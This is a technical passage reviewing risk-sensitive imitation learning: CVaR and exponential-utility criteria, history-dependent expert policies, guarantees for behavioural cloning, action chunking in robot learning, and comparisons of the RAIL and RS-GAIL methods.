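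Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that, for agents who care about the mean and variance of their total reward, a policy based on the time, the state and the total reward so far can do as well as any other if it can also randomise. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, another gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the agent may not exceed a variance of one half. Without randomising, it has to take the first action and gets nothing. If it takes the second action about 29 per cent of the time, it stays within the limit and gets 0.29 on average. An agent without a source of randomness can sometimes base its choices on an earlier event that has no bearing on its reward instead, and an observer could easily misread that dependence.

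Randomising is useful here because of the limit on variance. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) solves a version of the mean-variance problem in which a deterministic, history-dependent policy is optimal. The method guesses a mean, solves an augmented MDP for it and then searches for the best guess. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that deciding whether a policy can meet given targets for mean and variance is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Few people could do such calculations in their heads, so a mean-variance model of a human expert is at best an approximation.

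### When past gains drop out

The third premise has an important exception. If an agent has the exponential utility $U(G)=-e^{-\lambda G}$ with $\lambda>0$, and already holds $y$ with a random amount $R$ still to come, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda(y+R)}\big]=e^{-\lambda y}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda R}\big].$$

Past gains multiply the value of every option by the same positive number, so they cannot change which option is best, and the optimal policy is Markovian. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace the study of this criterion in MDPs to Howard and Matheson (1972).

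At the desk, an exponential player is indifferent between the sure 50 and the gamble when $\lambda$ is about 0.0096 per euro. Above that value she always plays safe, and below it she always gambles, however much money she already has. Her choice still shows which side of the threshold she is on. Demonstrations can therefore carry a risk attitude even when the expert's choices don't depend on history.

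Exponential utility poorly describes someone whose wealth changes a lot, because it implies that a millionaire and a pauper would treat the same 50-euro bet alike. But when the stakes are small compared with what the person already has, many smooth utility functions behave almost like an exponential one. An expert's past gains may then affect her choices too little to detect in a recording.

Discounting also makes the policy depend on time. In an example that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz take from Jaquette (1976), a player repeatedly chooses between a bold gamble, which pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and a cautious one, which pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Each round counts a quarter as much as the one before. With $\lambda=1$, the cautious gamble is worth 1.10 to her in the first round and the bold one 0.67. In the second round, the cautious gamble is worth 0.32 and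 the bold one 0.38, so she switches to the bold gamble and stays with it. An imitator that sees the round number can copy this policy without knowing what she has won.

Past gains also drop out when an agent applies a risk measure recursively, one step at a time, instead of to the total return. The value of a state is then

$$V(s)=\max_a\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho\big(V(s')\big)\big\},$$

where $\rho$ is the risk measure, applied to the random value of the next state. It covers only rewards still to come. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove that a stationary policy is optimal for a family of recursive measures that includes CVaR. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, prove the existence of Markovian optimal policies for a general class. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement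 Learning with a Generative Model*, who work with the recursive form of exponential utility, consider the recursive and total-return criteria not directly comparable and think that each suits some applications.

The two criteria can lead to different behaviour. At level 0.8, the desk gamble alone has a CVaR of 56.25, more than the sure 50, so a player who applies CVaR recursively always gambles. The player who applied it to her total gambled only when she had nothing. This undiscounted game is therefore a counterexample, for CVaR, to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's remark that the two approaches are equivalent without discounting, though the remark is true for exponential utility.

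The exponential exception also requires the goal to be a sum of rewards. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) considers other goals, such as exploring three rooms as evenly as possible, where a robot may need to remember which rooms it has already visited. For such goals, Markovian policies are not enough in general, even with the exponential criterion.

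Muni and colleagues conclude that standard imitation methods do not capture all the policies that are optimal for risk-sensitive experts. Some risk-sensitive experts do have Markovian policies, which these methods can represent.

### Fifteen people and a five-step game

Lazzati and Metelli used the five-step game to test whether people's choices depend on past gains. They gave the 15 participants complete information about the game and asked what they would do in 33 combinations of level, step and money won so far. Ten of the 15 had policies that depended on how much they had won.

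The design changes the money while keeping the level and step fixed, which isolates the money's effect better than recordings of ordinary behaviour could. The participants knew all the odds and did not have to remember their winnings, so hidden information and forgetfulness are unlikely explanations.

But the sample is small and unrepresentative. Even in a random sample, ten out of 15 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 38 and 88 per cent. The participants described their choices instead of playing, and seeing questions that differed only in the money may have led them to think the money ought to matter. Slips could also inflate the count. Thirty of the 33 questions belong to sets in which only the money varies. If one inconsistent answer is enough to count as history dependence, a participant who followed a fixed rule but slipped on an average of one answer in 28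 would have about a two-in-three chance of being counted.

Lazzati and Metelli also measured how well different utility curves fit the participants' policies. For each curve, they calculated the percentage by which a participant's policy fell short of the best possible expected utility. The average shortfall was 13 per cent for the square-root curve and 28 per cent for the linear one. The square-root curve fitted 12 participants better and three equally well. They take this as evidence against the assumption that people are risk-neutral.

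The measure favours concave curves, however. Suppose a player earned a sure 72 per cent of the best sum, with no risk involved anywhere. Her shortfall would still depend on the curve:

| Utility curve | Average shortfall in the study | Shortfall of a player with a sure 72 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 13% | 15% |
| Linear | 28% | 28% |
| Square | 45% | 48% |

The study's averages are close to what this measure would produce for players who were imperfect but not risk-averse. The square root's better fit is therefore weak evidence of risk aversion.

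Lazzati and Metelli also tested each participant's own utility curve, which they built by asking what chance of winning 5,000 euros, with nothing otherwise, would be as good as various sure sums. These curves had an average shortfall of 22 per cent, and only two participants' own curves fitted their play better than the shared square-root curve did. They suggest that people cannot apply their attitude to single gambles consistently over several steps, and that the square root may suit this game unusually well. The bias towards concave curves may also contribute. Ten participants' answers depended on money, but this does not establish that each was maximising a stable utility of total return.

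### Other reasons to depend on the past

History dependence has many more explanations outside the laboratory. A driver may slow down beside a parked van because she saw a child run behind it a moment earlier. If the recorded state contains only the van, her caution looks like a response to history, when she actually has information that the recording lacks. Lazzati and Metelli cite earlier work that identified this partial observability as a cause of non-Markovian demonstrations. *IDIL* (2024), which models experts whose intentions change during a task, adds that human behaviour often depends on factors beyond the state. Habit can also make behaviour depend on history, for instance when someone repeats her last action because it is familiar.

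Bäuerle and Rieder's result offers a partial test of whether an expert maximises the utility of her total return. If she does, she should make the same choice in any two histories with the same step, state and running total, unless several actions are tied for best. If her choices differ systematically, something other than that utility must explain the difference. Passing the test is less informative, because a winning streak can also affect a player's choices by changing her mood or habits.

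The test requires the rewards, which demonstrations often lack. Lazzati and Metelli point out that when the reward is unknown, the state has to include the whole sequence of past states and actions, because the running total of rewards can't be computed. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in a long task few will appear in the demonstrations more than once.

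## When does copying the policy copy the risk attitude too?

An expert with exponential utility can be risk-averse and still gain nothing from remembering earlier steps. Such experts are the strongest objection to the claim that standard imitation learning matches only expected return. If the expert and the imitator are both Markovian, an imitator that exactly matches the expert's occupancy measure also matches her policy in every state she visits, and therefore her whole return distribution.

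### Exact copies of Markovian experts

Ho and Ermon state the key result, which they credit to Syed and colleagues (2008), that at most one stationary policy produces a given occupancy measure. Its action probabilities are the same kind of ratio that BC learns, the frequency of each state-action pair divided by the frequency of the state. The same argument works step by step for Markovian policies that also use the step number. The ratio is undefined in states the expert never visits, but an exact copy never reaches those states either.

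The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$P^\pi(\tau)=p(s_1)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}p_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h).$$

The environment determines the first and last factors, so two agents with the same Markovian policy produce every trajectory with the same probability. Their returns have the same variance, CVaR at every level and certainty equivalent under any utility function. This holds for every reward function defined on state-action pairs, so the imitator does not need to know which reward the expert cares about.

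In the desk game with the 100-euro windfall, an exponential player with $\lambda=0.012$ always plays safe and ends with 50 or 150 euros, each half the time. BC learns to play safe at the desk and gets exactly the same distribution of returns. The three players who shared an occupancy measure but had different risks are not a counterexample, because only the imitator was Markovian.

### What behavioural cloning guarantees with finite data

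Real imitators have finite recordings, and Foster and colleagues prove that BC still controls the distribution of whole trajectories. In the formula for $P^\pi(\tau)$, only the action probabilities depend on the policy. Minimising BC's loss therefore means choosing the policy under which the recorded trajectories are most probable, which is maximum likelihood estimation. Standard theory then bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's trajectories and the expert's,

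$$D^2=\sum_\tau\Big(\sqrt{P^{\hat\pi}(\tau)}-\sqrt{P^{\pi_E}(\tau)}\Big)^2\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies, one of which must be the expert's. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no trajectory in common. The length of the task enters only through $|\Pi|$, so a long task need not require more recordings if the policy applies one rule throughout.

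This is much stronger than a guarantee about averages, and it covers experts who randomise. It also fits Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, where BC's error kept shrinking when the expert was Markovian.

The guarantee is weaker for the tail than for the average. For a deterministic expert, the analysis implies that the imitator departs from the expert at some step in at most a fraction $4D^2$ of runs. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 trajectories and 95 per cent confidence, that limit is about 13 per cent, so the average return can fall short by at most about 13 per cent of the range of possible returns. But the worst 5 per cent of runs could all be departures, so the bound does not constrain the CVaR at that level. By this calculation, limiting the average shortfall to a tenth of the range takes about 1,350 trajectories, compared with about 27,000 for the same limit on the CVaR gap.

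A copied policy can miss the expert's risk attitude when the match is only approximate, when the imitator matches only chosen features, when the environment changes, or when the expert relies on past events that the imitator cannot see.

### Small errors can fall in the tail

In the theorem by Lacotte and colleagues, a Wasserstein distance of $\delta$ between occupancy measures can allow a CVaR gap of at least $\delta/\alpha$. This distance is the least total movement of probability, weighted by distance, that turns one measure into the other. The theorem assumes that rewards at two state-action pairs differ by at most the distance between the pairs.

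A one-step example shows how the gap depends on the way losses are distributed across runs. The expert earns 100 euros in every run, and the distance between two outcomes is the difference between their payoffs. Each imitator in the table loses one euro on average, so $\delta=1$ in every row.

| Imitator's losses | Average of the worst 5% of runs | Gap to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 euro in every run | 99 | 1 |
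| 10 euros in one run out of 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 euros in one run out of 100 | 80 | 20 |

In the last row, a fifth of the worst 5 per cent of runs end with nothing, which gives the full factor of $1/0.05=20$. The factor is that large only when the losses occur in no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of runs.

The theorem describes the worst case, but it does not give an upper bound on the gap. In the desk game, the CVaRs of the square-root expert and her imitator differ even though their mismatch is zero.

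Lacotte and colleagues' experiments include both large and small amplification. They trained GAIL on noisy versions of standard control tasks, with trained policies as experts and $\alpha=0.3$. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, GAIL's average return was 296 against the expert's 333, a shortfall of 37. In the worst 30 per cent of runs, GAIL averaged 109 against the expert's 294, a shortfall of 185. These figures imply that GAIL averaged about 376 in its remaining runs, where the expert averaged 350. GAIL's higher returns in those runs partly offset its shortfall in the worst ones, so the mean alone understates how badly it did in them.

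On two simulated robots, the shortfall in the tail was almost the same as the shortfall in the mean (677 and 668 for a hopper, 1,099 and 1,109 for a walker). These results do not suggest that imitation errors are usually concentrated in the tail. A designer has to measure the tail separately to know whether they are.

GAIL's optional bonus for randomness also causes mismatch. With finite data, it makes the imitator's actions less predictable and somewhat less like the expert's, so the imitator may occasionally take risks that a cautious expert never would.

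### Matching only chosen features

Abbeel and Ng's method compares average feature totals, and many policies can share those. Suppose the desk has a third action that pays nothing, and the only feature is the amount paid out. A cautious expert always takes the sure 50. An imitator that gambles two-thirds of the time and otherwise takes nothing also collects 50 on average:

$$\tfrac23\times75+\tfrac13\times0=50.$$

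The learner has matched the feature exactly, but it leaves the desk with nothing in two runs out of three. A non-Markovian expert, limited data or a changed environment can't explain the failure, because none of them is present here.

Ho and Ermon point out that matching over a narrow class of costs works only if some cost in the class explains the expert's behaviour well. No reward proportional to the payout explains why she refuses a gamble with a higher average. A feature that records which button she presses would solve the problem here, but in general matching ten features fixes only ten averages, while a stationary policy with 100 states and five actions has 400 free probabilities. Giving every state-action pair its own feature restores full occupancy matching and its need for data.

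### When the environment changes

A copied policy reproduces what the expert did in the environment where she was recorded, but she might act differently elsewhere. Foster and colleagues' bound compares trajectories in that environment, so it does not extend to new odds or stakes.

Two exponential players, with $\lambda=0.012$ and $\lambda=0.02$, both always take the sure 50 over an even chance of 150, so their recordings are identical and BC makes the same perfect copy of each. If the prize rises from 150 to 300, the first player values the gamble at about 55.5 euros and takes it, while the second values it at about 34.5 and still plays safe. If the desk looks the same to the imitator, it also keeps playing safe and so no longer matches the first player.

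More recordings of the original game would not help, because nothing in them distinguishes the two players. To adapt as the expert would, an imitator needs either an estimate of her risk attitude or recordings from situations where the two players choose differently. New transition probabilities can also take the imitator to states the expert never visited, where her occupancy measure does not determine the policy.

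### Giving the imitator a memory

If the expert's actions depend on her past, the imitator can be given that past too, by treating the entire history up to the present as the state. Every policy is then Markovian. Occupancy measures correspond to policies again, and the guarantee for BC also holds again, provided that the candidate policies include one that uses the history as she does.

Engineers have several ways to do this. A recurrent network updates an internal summary after each observation, and a transformer can use a list of past observations directly. With action chunking, the policy instead predicts several future actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before observing again. In the desk game, a two-action chunk that starts at the coin toss copies the expert exactly, because the state at that moment shows the result. But a chunk cannot respond to a windfall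 that arrives while it is running, or to an earlier one that its starting observation doesn't show.

The most direct recent evidence on imitating history-dependent experts comes from robotics. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a policy without a memory or a clock fails to match even the expert's success rate. An agent starts at a random point on a line of $n$ states and must reach either end within $n$ steps. The expert picks a direction at random and keeps to it, so she always succeeds.

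The clone observes only its position. Near the right-hand end, most recorded visits come from runs heading right, because most starting points lie to the left. At position $s$ the clone therefore steps right with probability about $s/n$. Near the middle it steps left and right almost equally often and makes little progress. Its average distance from the middle grows by a factor of $e^2$ over $n$ steps, which is too slow for runs that start in the central 14 per cent of the line. On a long line its success rate is only $1-e^{-2}$ (about 86 per cent), even with unlimited recordings.

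This is consistent with the rule that equal occupancy measures give equal average returns, because the task has a deadline and a policy that doesn't receive the step number cannot match the expert's occupancy measure at every step. If the clone received the step number, it would match that measure and always succeed, though its trajectories would still differ from the expert's. Lazzati and colleagues note that robot policies do not normally receive the step number.

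Human demonstrators create similar problems when they pause. In one recorded task, a person moves a robot arm to a drawer handle, waits for several steps and then pulls. The scene barely changes during the wait, so a policy that sees only the present has to choose at random whether to wait or pull. On a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each, such policies succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Policies that executed chunks of ten actions reached 89 per cent, and policies that acted on the observation from five steps earlier reached 94 per cent.

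Memory explains only part of why chunks help. Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much a task's demonstrations depended on history and how much chunks helped on that task. They attribute the rest of the benefit to smaller compounding errors and to an effect like averaging over several models. They also report that policies conditioned on the full history usually perform very poorly in practice, which they attribute to the amount of data such policies need.

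Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give history dependence a larger role in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. For a furniture-assembly task, they scripted one expert that used only what the policy could observe and another with hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements. Policies trained on the first expert did best when they took a new observation after every action. Policies trained on the second did best when they executed several actions between observations, as did policies trained on human demonstrations.

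The disagreement may be due to the amount of data. Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more demonstrations. When they used only 100, blind execution helped even with the expert that needed no memory, because compounding errors matter more with so few demonstrations.

Their results with longer memories also depend on the amount of data. With 1,000 demonstrations from the history-dependent script, policies given 12 to 20 frames succeeded up to 93.2 per cent of the time, against 90.6 per cent for the best policy given two. With 200 demonstrations, the long-memory policies still did badly when they took a new observation after every few actions. When a real robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best success rate was 75 per cent with two frames, 90 per cent with eight and 75 per cent with twelve. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so those differences could be due to chance.

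Some tasks are impossible without memory. A robot that lifts a cup, inspects it and puts it back sees almost the same scene before and after, but has to act differently. *Chronos* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that keeps a summary of the entire run. On a benchmark of such tasks, the policy succeeded 73.6 per cent of the time, against 11.2 per cent for a leading model that acts on the current observation. On three memory-dependent tasks with real robot arms, the figures were 72 per cent and zero. Memory probably accounts for much but not all of the gap, because the systems also differ in other ways and another system with memory reached only about 51 per cent on the benchmark.

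None of these experiments tests whether the imitator has the expert's attitude to risk. They measure success rates, and if a run can only succeed or fail, the success rate determines the whole return distribution. A test of risk attitude needs returns that can vary in size and an expert who gives up some average return to change the spread of returns.

### How much data a memory needs

Learning a policy with memory can take many trajectories because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli prove that for some experts and some environments with $S$ states and $H$ steps, any algorithm that learns from $(S-1)^{H-1}-1$ trajectories has an expected error of at least $1/(2e)$, or about 0.18, even if it is given the exact environment and reward. The error is the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's return distributions,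 which is the largest difference in probability between them over all sets of returns.

With 11 states and six steps,

$$(S-1)^{H-1}=10^5=100{,}000.$$

A simple example explains the size of the error. Suppose every run starts in the same state and then moves at random among ten other states, so that 100,000 histories are equally likely by the last step. The expert then chooses between two final actions, and her choice after one history is unrelated to her choice after any other. In 99,999 recordings, about $1/e$ of the histories, or 37 per cent, never appear. The imitator has to guess after these and is wrong half the time, so the error is about $1/(2e)$ if every combination of history and final action has its own return. With 11 steps instead of six, there are ten billion histories.

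Real behaviour may be much easier to copy, because the bound relies on an expert whose choices follow no pattern. Someone who gambles with 1,000 euros in her pocket will probably also gamble with 1,010, and a neural network can use that regularity. Many environments also produce a few histories far more often than the rest. The human demonstrators on the 90-task benchmark were easiest to predict from what they had seen half a second earlier, which suggests much of their dependence on the past was short-lived.

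Lazzati and Metelli prove that when the reward is known, a policy that uses only the step, the state and the running total of rewards can reproduce any expert's return distribution exactly. If each step in the example pays a whole number of euros from 0 to 10, the running total before the last step has only 51 possible values. With ten possible states, that makes 510 situations to learn instead of 100,000.

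Foster and colleagues' bound requires far fewer trajectories when the expert is known to follow a simple rule. Suppose only the final choice is unknown. If the candidates include every way of assigning one of two actions to each of the 100,000 histories, the bound requires about 1.4 million trajectories to bring $D^2$ below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. If the candidates include only rules that have her gamble whenever her running total reaches some threshold, with a separate threshold for each state, about 850 are enough.

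This simplification depends on knowing the rewards and choosing the right summary of the past. If the expert reacts to something else, such as how long ago she last lost, a policy that uses the running total can match her returns in the recorded game without capturing how she chooses.

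## Does adding a tail-risk term to adversarial imitation solve the problem?

Adding a tail-risk term to GAIL can make the imitator's worst runs less bad, but it does not reliably reproduce the expert's risk attitude. Researchers proposed two such methods between 2017 and 2019, both using CVaR. On a noisy balancing task, the better one closed about half the gap between GAIL's CVaR and the expert's. Both methods use a single tail level that the designer picks in advance, and they train memoryless policies.

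These papers use costs instead of rewards, so a return of 333 appears as a cost of −333. Lower values are better for both the mean and CVaR.

### RAIL

In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) generated 250 runs each from experts and from GAIL imitators on simulated robots. On a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, the imitators had more runs that went very badly than the experts did. They concluded that GAIL was not reliable enough for uses such as robotic surgery and driving, so they added a CVaR penalty to its objective and called the result risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL).

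The imitator does not know the true costs, so RAIL computes the cost of a run from the classifier's output:

$$C_D(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\,c\big(D(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the imitator, and $c$ is an increasing function. The "worst" runs are therefore the ones that look least like the expert's, which need not be the ones with the highest true cost. With $H(\pi)$ for GAIL's bonus for randomness, the full objective is

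$$\min_{\pi,\nu}\max_D\Big\{-H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)]+\lambda\Big(\nu+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(C_D(\tau)-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big)\Big\}.$$

The first three terms are GAIL's. The last is $\lambda$ times the imitator's CVaR, and the best value of $\nu$ is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Generate trajectories with the current policy.
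2. Score them with the classifier and estimate the CVaR of the scores.
3. Update the classifier to separate the imitator from the expert and to raise the imitator's CVaR.
4. Change the policy slightly to lower both the GAIL loss and the CVaR.
5. Move $\nu$ towards the threshold of the worst fraction.

Santara and colleagues tested RAIL on five tasks with $\alpha=0.1$, using between 18 and 240 expert trajectories and tuning $\lambda$ separately for each task. The table gives the average true cost of the worst 10 per cent of runs.

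| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

RAIL beat GAIL on all five tasks. In a conference version, also called *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2018) add that RAIL's average performance was no worse than GAIL's.

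However, these figures come from 50 trajectories per policy, so each is an average of about five runs. On Hopper, the expert's worst tenth of runs begins at a cost of −3,755 but averages −2,675. Two failed runs out of 50 would be enough to produce that average and RAIL's apparent lead over the expert. On Walker, GAIL already did better than the expert in the worst tenth, so its tail was not always heavier than the expert's.

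### RS-GAIL

Risk-sensitive GAIL (RS-GAIL), which Lacotte and colleagues published at a conference in 2019, brings the expert's tail into the objective. Part of their motive was their theorem on how small mismatches can grow in the tail. The imitator should have the lowest possible average cost, provided that its CVaR is no worse than the expert's:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[C^\pi]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^\pi)\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^{\pi_E}).$$

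Since the true cost is unknown, an opponent again picks the cost function $f$ that makes the imitator look worst. A multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constraint into a penalty, and the opponent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[C_f^\pi]-\mathbb{E}[C_f^{\pi_E}]+\lambda\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_f^\pi)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_f^{\pi_E})\big)-\psi(f),$$

where $\psi$ is a penalty on the cost function, as in GAIL.

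Unlike an expected cost, CVaR is not linear in the occupancy measure, but it becomes an ordinary average once we change how much each trajectory counts:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^\pi)=\max_\zeta\sum_\tau \zeta(\tau)\,P^\pi(\tau)\,C(\tau),\qquad 0\le\zeta(\tau)\le\frac1\alpha,\qquad \sum_\tau\zeta(\tau)P^\pi(\tau)=1.$$

The weights that maximise this sum are $1/\alpha$ for runs in the worst fraction $\alpha$ and zero for the rest. Lacotte and colleagues call the state-action visit counts under these weights a distorted occupancy measure, and CVaR is linear in this measure.

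The desk game with the 100-euro windfall shows why this helps. With $\alpha=1/4$, the expert loses the coin toss and then plays safe in all of her worst quarter of runs. The imitator also loses the toss in its worst quarter, but in half of those runs it then gambles and loses. Their ordinary occupancy measures are the same, but their distorted occupancy measures differ, and the CVaR is 50 euros for the expert and 25 for the imitator.

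Which runs count as the worst depends on the cost function, and the opponent may pick any. RS-GAIL therefore has to consider every allowed reweighting, which gives a whole set of distorted occupancy measures for each agent. Lacotte and colleagues prove that the opponent's best score is

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}^{\pi}}\ \min_{d'\in\mathcal{D}^{\pi_E}}\ \psi^*\big((1+\lambda)(d-d')\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}^\pi$ and $\mathcal{D}^{\pi_E}$ are the imitator's and the expert's sets. In words, the opponent picks the reweighted version of the imitator's behaviour that lies furthest from anything in the expert's set. Each weight is a mixture, $(1+\lambda\zeta)/(1+\lambda)$, so that the average still matters along with the tail. If $\lambda=0$, each set shrinks to a single ordinary occupancy measure and the method is GAIL again. One version of RS-GAIL measures distance by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,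 as GAIL does, and another by the Wasserstein distance.

Training resembles RAIL's, except that each round also finds where the expert's own worst fraction begins. The classifier then learns to widen the gap between the imitator and the expert in combined mean and CVaR, and the policy takes a small step to reduce the imitator's combined value. Lacotte and colleagues try a few values of $\lambda$ instead of solving for it.

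### What RS-GAIL's designers dispute about RAIL

Their main objection is that RAIL compares the imitator's risk with the expert's *average* behaviour. Its objective does not include the expert's tail risk, so it penalises risk equally whether the expert is timid or reckless. Even an exact copy of a risk-taking expert would be penalised for its worst runs. Santara and colleagues say openly that they aim to reduce tail risk "irrespective of the expert's risk preferences". That may be reasonable as a safety measure, depending on whether users want an imitator to be more cautious than the expert, but it does not imitate the expert's risk attitude.

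Lacotte and colleagues also point out that RAIL's test tasks were deterministic, so the policies were the only source of randomness. Since every risk attitude favours the same actions in such an environment, GAIL's heavy tails must come from imperfect copying. A lower CVaR on these tasks is therefore evidence that the robot is more dependable, but not that it matches the expert's risk attitude more closely. They used the same GAIL implementation and did not see the poor tail performance that had motivated RAIL.

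Their remaining complaint concerns a gradient in RAIL's appendix. The classifier's update needs to know how the total cost of a run changes when the cost of each visited state-action pair changes. The published derivation replaces all those separate effects with one number,

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t=\frac{1-\gamma^{L}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L$ is the length of the run. This number cannot tell the classifier which pairs made the run costly. The criticism looks right as far as the printed formula goes, though a wrong formula in an appendix doesn't prove that the experiments used it. Lacotte and colleagues corrected the gradient in their own version of RAIL before comparing the methods.

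Some recent work still limits risk as RAIL does, without reference to the expert's own tail. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to the imitation loss when the CVaR of a safety violation rises above zero. The designer sets the safety limits and the tolerated risk, and the penalty is zero as long as the imitator stays within them.

### Results on noisy tasks

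For a fairer test, Lacotte and colleagues added randomness to CartPole, a pole-balancing task. A push to the right always applies the normal force, but a push to the left has a one-in-five chance of applying a random multiple of it, from zero to eight. The expert policy was trained to do well on CVaR, and each imitator learned from 100 of its trajectories. RS-GAIL used $\alpha=0.3$ and $\lambda=0.5$, which makes a run in the worst 30 per cent count about 2.7 times as much as any other.

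Training never settles completely, so they tested each of the last 100 policies on 300 trajectories, averaged the results, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. They also reported averages over the ten best of those policies.

| Cost on noisy CartPole | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, last 100 policies | −333 | −296 | −315 | −319 |
| CVaR at 0.3, last 100 policies | −294 | −109 | −163 | −208 |
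| CVaR at 0.3, ten best policies | −294 | −258 | −229 | −278 |

Over the last 100 policies, RAIL closed 29 per cent of GAIL's CVaR gap to the expert and RS-GAIL closed 54 per cent. The two methods' 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap. Both also improved the mean, so on this task reducing tail risk did not worsen average performance.

With the ten best policies, RS-GAIL's lead over GAIL shrinks from 99 to 20, and RAIL falls behind GAIL. Much of GAIL's poor tail therefore comes from unstable training, in which good policies alternate with bad ones. But picking the ten best requires the true cost, which an imitator normally doesn't have. Someone who stopped training at an arbitrary point would get results closer to the middle row.

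The CartPole expert also makes the problem easier than usual. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) lists the method that trained it among those that produce Markovian policies. An exact copy of a Markovian expert has the same return distribution, so the experiment tests how well each method limits the damage from inexact copying, not whether a tail term can recover a risk attitude that shows only in how the expert responds to past gains.

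The other tasks provide less evidence. On a noisy pendulum, no imitator came close to the expert's CVaR of 401. GAIL reached 1,495, RAIL 1,527 and RS-GAIL 1,419, and their confidence intervals overlapped. The Wasserstein version of RS-GAIL beat a Wasserstein version of GAIL on CartPole, but its CVaR of −59 was worse than that of ordinary GAIL. Lacotte and colleagues suspect their networks were too small for the Wasserstein version.

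RS-GAIL and RAIL had similar CVaRs on Hopper (−5,202 and −5,141) and Walker (−6,111 and −6,012), and both did better than GAIL. But with $\lambda=0.05$, each run in the worst 30 per cent counted only 1.17 times as much as a run outside it, so the tail-risk term had little effect on the objective.

The noise on these two tasks is also a doubtful stand-in for risk. The expert learned on the original deterministic task. Lacotte and colleagues then multiplied each cost by a random positive factor, which tends to be larger in regions the expert seldom visits, so that those regions would count as risky. But most costs on these tasks are negative, so they are really rewards. Suppose two regions both have an original cost of −1, and the factor is twice as large in the rarely visited one. Every draw then gives twice the reward there. The rewards vary more, but even a very cautious agent would prefer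 them, so an expert who stays away is not showing caution.

### Learning from the tail takes a lot of data

Of 100 expert trajectories, 30 fall in the tail at $\alpha=0.3$ but only five at $\alpha=0.05$, where getting 30 would take 600 trajectories. If a failure occurs in 1 per cent of the expert's runs, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 recordings contain no example of it, and RS-GAIL would then underestimate the risk the expert accepts. RAIL avoids this problem because it never estimates the expert's tail.

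The imitator's own runs are cheaper, at least in a simulator, but training wastes most of them. Luo and Delage give the usual estimate of the direction in which to change a policy with parameters $\theta$. For returns $R$ from $N$ sampled trajectories, it is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R(\tau_i)\le \hat q}\big(R(\tau_i)-\hat q\big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i),$$

where $\hat q$ is the return at which the worst fraction $\alpha$ ends. Trajectories above $\hat q$ contribute nothing, however much the agent could have learned from them. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) names this problem "blindness to success".

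Such training can stall completely in the desk game. Suppose $\alpha=0.2$ and a player who can't see the money gambles nine times out of ten. She ends with nothing in 22.5 per cent of runs, so in a large batch the whole worst fifth consists of zeros. Then $\hat q$ is zero, every term in the sum vanishes and the policy stops changing. Playing safe would raise her CVaR from 0 to 50 euros, but the runs where she plays safe all lie outside the tail. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the chance of escaping such a trap falls exponentially as the share of equally bad outcomes grows beyond $\alpha$.

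Several remedies make better use of the imitator's runs, but they cannot add information about the expert's tail that the recordings lack. Lacotte and colleagues first trained RAIL and the Jensen–Shannon version of RS-GAIL with 100 rounds of plain GAIL, to keep them out of poor local solutions. *Return Capping* (2025) replaces every return above a cap with the cap, which lets all trajectories contribute. Luo and Delage add a second objective that learns the quantiles of the return from all the data.

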